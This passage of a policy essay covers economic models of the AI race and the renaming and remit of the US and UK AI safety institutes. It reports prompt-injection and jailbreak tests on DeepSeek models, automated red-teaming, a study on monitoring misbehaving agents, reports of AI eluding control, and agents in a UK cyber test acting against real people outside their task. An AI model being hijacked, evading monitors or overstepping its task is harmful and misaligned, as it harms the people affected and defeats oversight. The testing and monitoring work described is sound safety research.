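| No rule | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| At least 0.8, leader only | Rival | Just under 0.5 | Just over 50% |
| Full safety, leader only | Rival | Just under 0.7 | Just over 30% |
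| At least 0.8, both teams | Leader | 1 | 0% |

If only the leader must meet a minimum safety level of 0.8, the rival can win with any safety level below 0.5. It prefers to do so because winning is worth almost 0.5 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.4. The country with the rule loses the race, and the world becomes more dangerous. This example strongly supports the case against unilateral rules. Dario Amodei made essentially the same argument when he told Congress that an American pause would hand AI's power to adversaries.

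But if a stricter unilateral rule requires the leader to be fully safe, the rival can be fairly careful and still win, so the risk falls below its level with no rule. In this example, a leader-only floor raises the risk if it lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and lowers it above 0.9. The leader loses the race in both ranges, so a government that cares about winning would reject the rule even where it makes everyone safer.

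If both teams must keep safety at 0.8 or higher, the risk cannot exceed 20%. In this example it is lower, because a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose full safety and still finish first against a rival that cannot go below 0.8. The risk would reach 20% only if the teams were level. This is the formal argument for common rules, but it assumes that both sides obey them, and real agreements need some way to ensure that.

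All of this assumes that safety slows developers a lot. Suppose it slows them only a quarter as much, so that the score is *c* − 0.25*s*. To overtake a fully safe leader that is 0.3 ahead, the rival would now have to cut its safety by 1.2, which is impossible because the most it can cut is 1. The leader chooses full safety without being required to, and a rule that applied only to the leader would do no harm. Even when the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

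In general, if each unit of safety reduces speed by *k* units, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *k* is a simple version of what researchers call the safety tax, the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. The model cannot show how large *k* is, but it does show that, below the maximum, the leader chooses less safety as *k* rises. The second assumption that Abiri finds behind the Regulation Sacrifice, that oversight slows developers down substantially, amounts to saying that *k* is large.

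### Whether rivals follow a careful developer

Some newer models are more favorable to unilateral restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and the slower race can leave all of them better off. A law is more credible than a promise because it is harder for a firm to abandon, so this result gives some formal support to unilateral rules.

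In the two-team example, the rival also chooses more safety when the leader does. With no rule, the rival cuts its safety to 0.3 to keep pressure on the leader. When a rule requires the leader to choose at least 0.8, the rival raises its own safety to almost 0.5. But the rival now wins, and it is still less careful than the leader would have been.

In Gan's model, how labs respond to a rival's restraint depends on what they stand to gain. If one of three labs shows a little restraint, the others slow down when the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or not, and speed up when it is worth less. Larger restraint by one lab slows the others in the baseline, but only partially. A common rule has a much larger effect, lengthening the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months and cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If the rule may delay AI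 by no more than a year, the chance falls only to 47%.

A companion paper, Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), covers two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader pauses, this source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader can therefore exercise some caution unilaterally without being caught, but not indefinitely.

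The rule's effect also depends on its design. A cap on the leader's monthly risk makes the leader safer but raises global risk if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader mostly towards the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how the danger changes with the number of teams and with what the teams know. Their formulas give the following risks when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

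| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually reduce safety because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more for winning than risk-taking does. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

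The three researchers were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows nothing about its own position can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so it has less reason to do it. If everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader will take risks when the runner-up is close. Government testing offices that publish comparisons of American and Chinese models could therefore make developers less careful by accurately reporting a narrow gap.

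Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the result depends on how much luck affects who wins. In their version of the model, a better score improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee it. When luck matters little, they get the same formula for the leader's safety and the same danger from public information. When luck matters more, public information is safer than private information, because developers who can see that they are far apart compete less and those who are close gain less by reducing safety. Developers are therefore likely to be less reckless in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, than near the end of the race.

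The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, teams choose less safety, because each team bears the full burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit.

In most newer models, having more developers leads to less safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put less into safety and more into speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet, because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hit them anyway. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

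Competition among a developer's customers, by contrast, can raise safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines firms that buy access to an AI model and build products on it. Unsafe models cost these firms money, so they will pay more for safer ones, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The main version of the analysis has a single provider, so it does not include a race between developers.

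Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms deploy too soon when the first mover gains a lot, but may hold back when waiting lets them learn from a rival's experiments. Rhetoric that stresses the rewards of being first draws attention only to the incentive to deploy early.

### When developers spend safety on speed

In the two-team model, making safety easier to achieve never increases the danger. Later models are less encouraging, because a developer that finds a safer method can use it to go faster. Similarly, drivers with seat belts may drive less carefully, an effect economists call "risk compensation".

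Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe to explain how competition can offset a safety improvement. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. Systems are now safer at the same level of performance. But a company can also build a more powerful system at the level of risk it accepted before, and competition pushes it to do so. The increase in performance can cancel the whole safety benefit.

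Safety research still reduces risk when companies are already going as fast as they can, because they cannot turn extra safety into extra speed. Small safety discoveries may therefore help most among careless developers. Careful developers have room to speed up, so only a large discovery is sure to help among them. Safety research can even raise the total risk in this model, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions.

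In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels part of the safety benefit. A 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs didn't speed up. But the labs raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

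The same thing happens with required safety spending. If every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs still race at the maximum speed available to them, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. That is a large drop, but a common limit on speed produces a much larger one. Gan applies the point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, audits can make AI safer, but each lab still gains as much from going faster.

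### What the models leave out

Most of these models include only one kind of accident, a disaster that ruins everyone. Real AI systems also fail in smaller ways, and those failures often hurt the company responsible. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models something similar. In each of many rounds, developers that skip precautions may be found out, and customers then refuse their products. The more likely developers are to be found out, the less they gain by skipping precautions, even if they don't care about disasters. A small accident could also make everyone take the larger danger more seriously, an effect that models with a single all-or-nothing disaster cannot represent.

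Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model also chooses its safety level only once, but real developers watch each other for years and can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Race rhetoric could matter most in this middle range, since it gives each firm reason to expect the other to race.

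Transparency helps in this setting. If a firm can hide its latest progress, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information therefore applies best to a race in which developers have no time to respond to each other.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback. Participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and their willingness to take risks did not fully explain this. The result supports the models' basic claim that being behind, or believing so, can make people less careful. It shows little about how a company weighs the risk of a shared disaster, because the participants were not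 AI executives and a setback affected only the person who took the risk.

Public agencies barely appear in this literature. The safety floors above assume a regulator that everyone obeys, as does Gan's common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a government project that puts safety first, but it builds AGI itself and does not inspect anyone else's. A real testing office could lower the safety tax by running tests that developers would otherwise have to pay for, or it could fail to notice that a company had ignored a rule. Its powers and staff would also depend on politicians, who hear the same claims about the race as the developers do, whereas in the models a safety floor stays fixed however much everyone fears losing.

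## How the US AI Safety Institute was renamed and given new tasks

The American testing office has had three names in three years, but the government has rewritten its tasks only once. The Commerce Department drew up a new list of tasks in June 2025, when AISI became CAISI, and kept nearly every word of it when CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. The office changed more in other ways that year. It lost two directors, stopped reporting publicly on how safely particular AI systems performed, and began to answer informally to the White House.

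### What the first institute did

AISI set out to understand the risks of AI models and advise on reducing them. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it would focus on watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can distinguish it from real content. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* also describes early talks with allied governments about a level playing field for companies that operate globally. In May 2024, the institute published a strategy with three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support other institutions working on the subject.

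Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations of their major models. The institute never regulated anyone. In November 2024, it and the UK AI Safety Institute published the results of their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biological and cyber abilities and weak safeguards. The institute was therefore testing for national security dangers, and publishing its findings about an American company's product, well before "safety" was removed from its name.

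### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn AISI into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

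Lutnick justified the change by arguing against regulation, although the office couldn't regulate, and he did not say which of its standards had limited anyone. He did not mention China or warn that the United States might lose a race. But several of the new tasks make sense only if countries are competing. The task list released with his statement refers to "adversary" systems, "the state of international AI competition" and American "dominance".

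The table compares the office's aims under its three names.

| Subject | AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Risks of AI models and ways to reduce them | Security and potential of commercial AI | Same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Security dangers | Tests of cyber and biological abilities, among others | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Same |
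| Marking AI-made content | A priority | Absent | Absent |
| Adversaries' models | Not a stated priority | Tests for ability, back doors and foreign influence | Same |
| Other governments | Cooperation with allies | Resistance to "burdensome" rules on American technology | Same |
| International standards | Shared safety practices | "U.S. dominance" | Same |

The task with the least precedent is a diplomatic one, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A testing body that argues against foreign rules for American AI has a reason not to find serious faults in that AI. Lutnick also said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. Together these instructions come close to a dual mandate, in which one agency must both promote an industry and police it, although CAISI had no power to police anyone.

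The phrase "demonstrable risks" may also have narrowed the office's scope. It suits dangers that testers can measure, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a company's software, better than dangers nobody has yet seen, such as AI that escapes human control. But the list of examples begins with "such as", so it does not exclude other risks. By September 2026 there had been alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, as ABC News recounts, so a danger that sounded speculative in 2025 would now qualify.

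CAISI stayed inside NIST, and Lutnick promised regular cooperation with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The advocacy group ARI welcomed the change and argued that the administration understood that innovation and security "must go hand in hand". In MacKenzie's notice, ARI also traced NIST's work on frontier AI back to Trump's first term and noted that his budget proposal kept funding for AI research. But it told lawmakers that CAISI still needed "sufficient resources and authority", and later events have supported that warning more than ARI's optimism.

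### The switch to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that changed the official term for AI to "super intelligence". The order was about vocabulary, but race rhetoric surrounded it. *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (IANS, 2026) reports that Trump announced the change while backing self-regulation by the industry and pledging to preserve the American lead over China. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

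NIST quickly renamed its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*. The page was last edited on 30 September, the day after the order. NIST did not relabel everything, as the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

The testing office had its new name by 12 October, when Reuters used it. The government called it the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which puts innovation ahead of standards. Changing only the term for the technology would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The new order does not mean much, because the office's tasks barely changed. Apart from the new vocabulary, the version of the tasks that NIST publishes differs from Lutnick's in replacing references to the Information Technology Laboratory, a NIST division that works on standards, with the vaguer "NIST staff".

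The list no longer covers all of CAISI's work. It does not mention testing models before release, although Reuters reports that CAISI plays a role in the government's framework for such testing.

### Chinese models and American ones

The office's most visible new task was testing Chinese models. NIST announced an evaluation of leading DeepSeek models in the autumn of 2025. CAISI compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

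The security gap was much wider. CAISI's testers planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents worked with, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow them. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commenting on the report, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates".

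These results are useful to anyone deciding whether to build on DeepSeek. They are less useful for judging whether American models are safe, because a model can be far more secure than DeepSeek's and still not secure enough. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which is a reasonable concern for buyers but involves propaganda rather than dangerous abilities. This test matches the AI Action Plan's instruction to research Chinese models' "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

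The methods do not favour either country. In a March presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described ART (Automated Red-Teaming), a system that looks for ways to hijack AI agents. Ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. ART measures how much effort it takes to break a model, using an evolutionary search algorithm that generates many attacks, keeps the more successful ones and varies them. CAISI had run ART on both American and Chinese models, and told the committee that the Chinese models were much more vulnerable.

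Some of this work began before the office was renamed CAISI. It built a copy of a typical office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and used it to study agent hijacking. It published its first experiments in January 2025, shortly before Trump's inauguration, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Fourteen months later, NIST presented the experiments to its advisers as the work of CAISI, the same office under its new name.

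CAISI evaluated Chinese models again in 2026. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, as NIST announced, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI did not need the developers' permission.

CAISI needs developers' permission to test American models before release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives. The number of companies under agreement therefore grew after "safety" was removed from the institute's name. In June, an executive order set the requested period of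 access to advanced models before publication at about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports.

According to NIST's presentation, companies that sign such agreements give the office privileged access to models before and after release, and waive their terms of service so that government testers can try to break the safeguards. The two sides share the results confidentially to improve safeguards and testing methods.

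There are good reasons for confidentiality. A published account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, and companies would hesitate to open unreleased products to an office that might embarrass them. But the Action Plan encourages the office to publish its evaluations of Chinese models, while its results on American models go to the companies that made them. People who read only the office's reports would therefore learn much more about the failings of DeepSeek than about those of American systems, which more Americans use. AISI's report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that the office can publish something about an American model without revealing dangerous details.

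### What the office says it is for

The March presentation also lists CAISI's "focus areas", which are franker about competition than Lutnick's statement:

- supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy
- shaping the international environment to help the adoption of American AI
- tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China"
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
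- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the fourth item on this list resembles AISI's original purpose. The list as a whole makes the office look as if it had become a trade and intelligence bureau.

The rest of the presentation makes that conclusion look exaggerated. CAISI was leading a task force on the national security risks of AI, with members from the departments of energy, homeland security and defence, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. It was testing models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities. It had drafted guidelines on automated testing, written about evaluation statistics and about monitoring models after release, and studied how AI agents cheat on tests. It had also asked the public how to secure AI agents and received about 400 replies. One planned guideline does reflect the AI race, since it would help developers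 prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale.

The Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", also called for safety work. It has more than 90 recommendations, and over 25 of them name NIST. One is for national security evaluations of AI, and another is for better methods of measuring what models can do. Race rhetoric gave the office a purpose that the new administration could accept, and that purpose included some of the testing that AISI's supporters wanted.

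Despite its title, the plan also includes instructions that have little to do with China. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. These topics are disputed in domestic politics, and deleting them seems unlikely to speed up American developers.

The consortium of outside organisations that advises the office also changed more in its stated purpose than in its work. NIST created it in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and more than 290 organisations belonged to it by March 2026. NIST relaunched it under a new name in May and announced a focus on "AI innovation and adoption", but all six of its task groups work on measuring and evaluating AI.

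### Money, directors and missing reports

The office receives $10 million a year for these duties, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the job. It proposes a new national laboratory under the Commerce Department that would study AI security risks and help the United States lead in international standards. As its title suggests, the proposal appeals to the administration's aims to argue for more capacity, much as Anthropic cited the AI race when it argued in 2025 for more government testing.

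The office was short of money, but it had survived the mass dismissals of recent federal hires in early 2025, which could have emptied it, and it published the DeepSeek evaluation that autumn. Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then stepped in, according to *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026). In November he was still the office's acting director while also running NIST.

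In August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why the office had suddenly stopped publishing findings on how safely certain AI systems were performing. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the office more money and support. OpenAI had its own interest in the matter, having proposed in 2025 that companies working with the office receive protection from state laws. On 8 November ABC News carried the Associated Press report that the office had stopped publishing its research altogether.

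"Altogether" was too strong within weeks, and may have been too strong already. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide that CAISSI released on 24 November, with public comment open until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with a model than without it, and it is the most important measure for testing whether AI could help a novice make a weapon. CAISSI also issued a document on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation, so it was paying attention to what can go wrong before a model reaches any customer.

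Congress had asked about reports on how particular models performed, but neither document contains such results. A guide to measuring uplift helps other testers, but it does not show whether the model someone is using has dangerous abilities.

On 28 October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, which it had developed with the office. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, with the best reaching about 67%. More worryingly, even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that the partnership began in February 2025, before either renaming.

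DualChem is good evidence that technical work continued under all three names, but weaker evidence that the public institution is healthy. The project took about twenty months, and a company that sells AI testing to governments announced the results.

### Closer to the White House

The reporting line began to shift in the same spring as the trouble over directors. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the office. Reuters wrote that the three CAISSI officials due to move to the White House would report to them. Kratsios once worked for Scale AI, whose partnership with the office predates his role in running it. By November, two former government officials were telling the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

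Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that displease the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others expect an office closer to the president to get more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since the office could be better funded but have less freedom to publish.

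CAISI has lost some independence, but less than it sounds, because it has always been part of the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss. Lutnick had already rewritten its tasks with a press release. But NIST, the technical agency that houses CAISI, has long measured things for people who disagree about policy, and its scientists could work at some distance from the president's advisers. An informal reporting line to the White House weakens that protection without leaving much of a record, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if a White House official asked for a change to a report.

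The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which ABC News uses as a comparison, belongs to a cabinet department. It crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. Its findings carry weight because buyers can see them and carmakers must meet the standards. CAISI currently has neither advantage. For an office with no legal powers, publishing its findings probably matters more than where it sits in government.

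While the testing office had no permanent director, Trump created another body to keep the United States ahead in AI. He announced the Super Intelligence Force on his social media platform on 4 October 2026, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes its stated purpose, which is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in the technology.

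Four executives head the Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said it would coordinate the federal government's work on AI and protect and improve American lives. He did not say what powers it would have or how it would carry out oversight, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). By November, the White House had said that Trump had formally established the Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks of AI. In the same statement, a reply to questions about CAISSI, the White House promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI" but did not answer the specific questions.

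Going by what Trump has announced, the Force is not a safety institution. It has not taken over the testing office either, since the three officials were due to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, not Clayton. Trump chose to personally announce a body for leading the world in AI, while the body for testing AI had a small budget and a director on loan.

### How much of this the race explains

The seven ways in which a safety institution can change give the following picture:

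| Item | Change since 2024 | Does competition explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" removed in 2025, "SI" added in 2026 | Partly; Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation |
| Mandate | Adversaries' models, foreign rules and standards added; watermarking dropped | Yes for the additions |
| Legal powers | Still none over companies | No change to explain |
| Budget | $10 million a year | Poorly |
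| Staff and leadership | Two directors gone within months in 2026 | No sign of it |
| Publication | Reports on particular models stopped by August 2026; guidance continued | Poorly |
| Reporting line | Informal reporting to the White House | Weakly; an official blamed poor coordination |

Competition explains the institute's new mandate better than it explains the removal of "safety" from the name. Testing Chinese models, opposing foreign rules and seeking "dominance" of standards are all directly about competition, and the Action Plan turned them into a programme of work. The secretary announced the new name five months after a change of government, and he attacked his predecessors' approach without mentioning a rival country. A new administration with no interest in China might well have made the same change.

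The AI race does not explain the office's weaknesses in 2026 well. A government that believed its own rhetoric about the race would presumably want the office that measures Chinese AI to have more than $10 million and a director who stays. It would also want the office to keep publishing, because reports like the one on DeepSeek gave Lutnick a chance to boast. Stopping reports on both Chinese and American models deprives the government of good publicity as well as bad. Neglect, quarrels over who controls AI policy, and caution about annoying companies are more natural explanations, though the government has not given one.

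The race could help explain these weaknesses. If officials think safety testing slows American companies down, they may neglect it without saying so and focus on a Super Intelligence Force instead. Abiri's Regulation Sacrifice would predict something like this. But the same officials signed new testing agreements and asked companies for early access to their models in May and June 2026, which doesn't fit this explanation well. No evidence has come to light that officials neglected the office because of the race, such as a memo refusing it money because tests slow companies down.

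There is therefore a good case that the office's work has continued. The voluntary agreements, the cyber, biological and chemical tests, and the research on AI agents all survived two renamings, and a politically safer name may have helped them survive. The case for decline is stronger when it comes to the office's ability to publish unwelcome findings. AISI published findings on an American model before the 2025 change. The office now depends on companies for access, on the White House for direction and on a small budget, and a critical report on a leading American model could put all three at risk.

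The bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 would establish the office in law, so a commerce secretary could no longer redefine it by press release. The bill would offer stronger protection if it also required the office to publish its findings on American models, with the dangerous details removed.

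## How safety institutes changed in Britain and other countries

Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name almost four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Nearly two years later, the UK AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart and still publishes its findings.

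### What Kyle announced in Munich

The new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. These risks included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study such crimes with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the institute would assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

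The institute would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle argued that this matched what the public expects of such a body, and that its staff were scientists, not politicians. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in the department dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination by AI systems.

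It was odd for Kyle to rule out work on freedom of speech, since the institute tests whether models can help someone make a weapon. The exclusion makes more sense as reassurance to people who suspected that AI safety work was censorship, as Howard Lutnick did when he renamed the American institute that June. Kyle may have been thinking of such people in Washington, but he did not say so.

The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, not the institute, negotiated the agreement, so the institute did not acquire a dual mandate. But the government was now seeking Anthropic as a partner in economic growth while government scientists looked for faults in Anthropic's models.

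Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, partly supports these claims, because Kyle called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and included it among the institute's subjects. The American task list of June 2025 does not mention that danger.

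Kyle made a mild version of the race argument. Most of his reasons concerned crime, national security and growth, and he promised that testing would be no "barrier to market access". Near the end, though, he said that success depended on the democratic world rallying together "to maintain our leadership in AI". He spoke of democracies together rather than a single nation, named no rival, and did not claim that only one side can win. He mentioned DeepSeek only as an example of how suddenly innovation can arrive, although he also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

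Kyle spoke less than four weeks after DeepSeek released R1 and only days after the Paris summit, where Vance attacked excessive regulation and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. The timing is consistent with fear of Chinese progress, a wish to please the new American administration, or an unrelated plan to do more about crime.

### What the institute has done since

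The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the chancellor promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The institute also funds research elsewhere. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government justified on grounds of national security and in the hope that public confidence would speed up the adoption of AI. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, supports research on making AI systems act as their designers intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the project's funding at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Taking research money from a company it tests gives the institute a possible conflict of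 interest, though the sum is small compared with its own budget.

Much of the institute's work in 2026 concerned cyberattacks. In April it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. The new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said this had made other governments curious about the institute's methods, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Also in April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming capable of work that had required rare expertise.

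Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about a trend the institute had measured and published in May (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is about fivefold growth a year. Most recent models were well ahead of even that pace.

In another study, the AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well at cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American office evaluated the same two Chinese models, but the British scientists presented their result as a comparison of open and closed models, not of China and America. Hospitals and banks can use a result presented this way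 to estimate how long they have before an ability now behind a company's safeguards becomes free to download.

Some of the institute's research does not concern criminals or foreign enemies. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported on whether people can still catch AI agents that misbehave. A common safeguard is a second AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and blocks the agent before it does harm. In pre-release tests, the institute tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

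The most convincing evidence of openness is a report that embarrassed the institute, which advises others on security. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. The institute then stopped its riskiest tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed before resuming most of its work around the start of October: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. Narayan, the institute's own minister, told Parliament that existing best practice would almost certainly have prevented this and similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

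On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, an article in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), called the letter ominous and linked it to a breakthrough that has sped up AI development and to the danger that the people behind it lose control.

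The public record of the institute's work has gaps. Kyle said in Munich that Britain would share its results on models from other countries with allies but could not discuss them in public. The later study of open models shows that the institute relaxed this restriction at least in part. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

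### Why London and Washington diverged

Both institutes turned towards national security within four months of each other, and both had recently come under a new governing party, so neither the timing nor the change of government can explain the difference between them.

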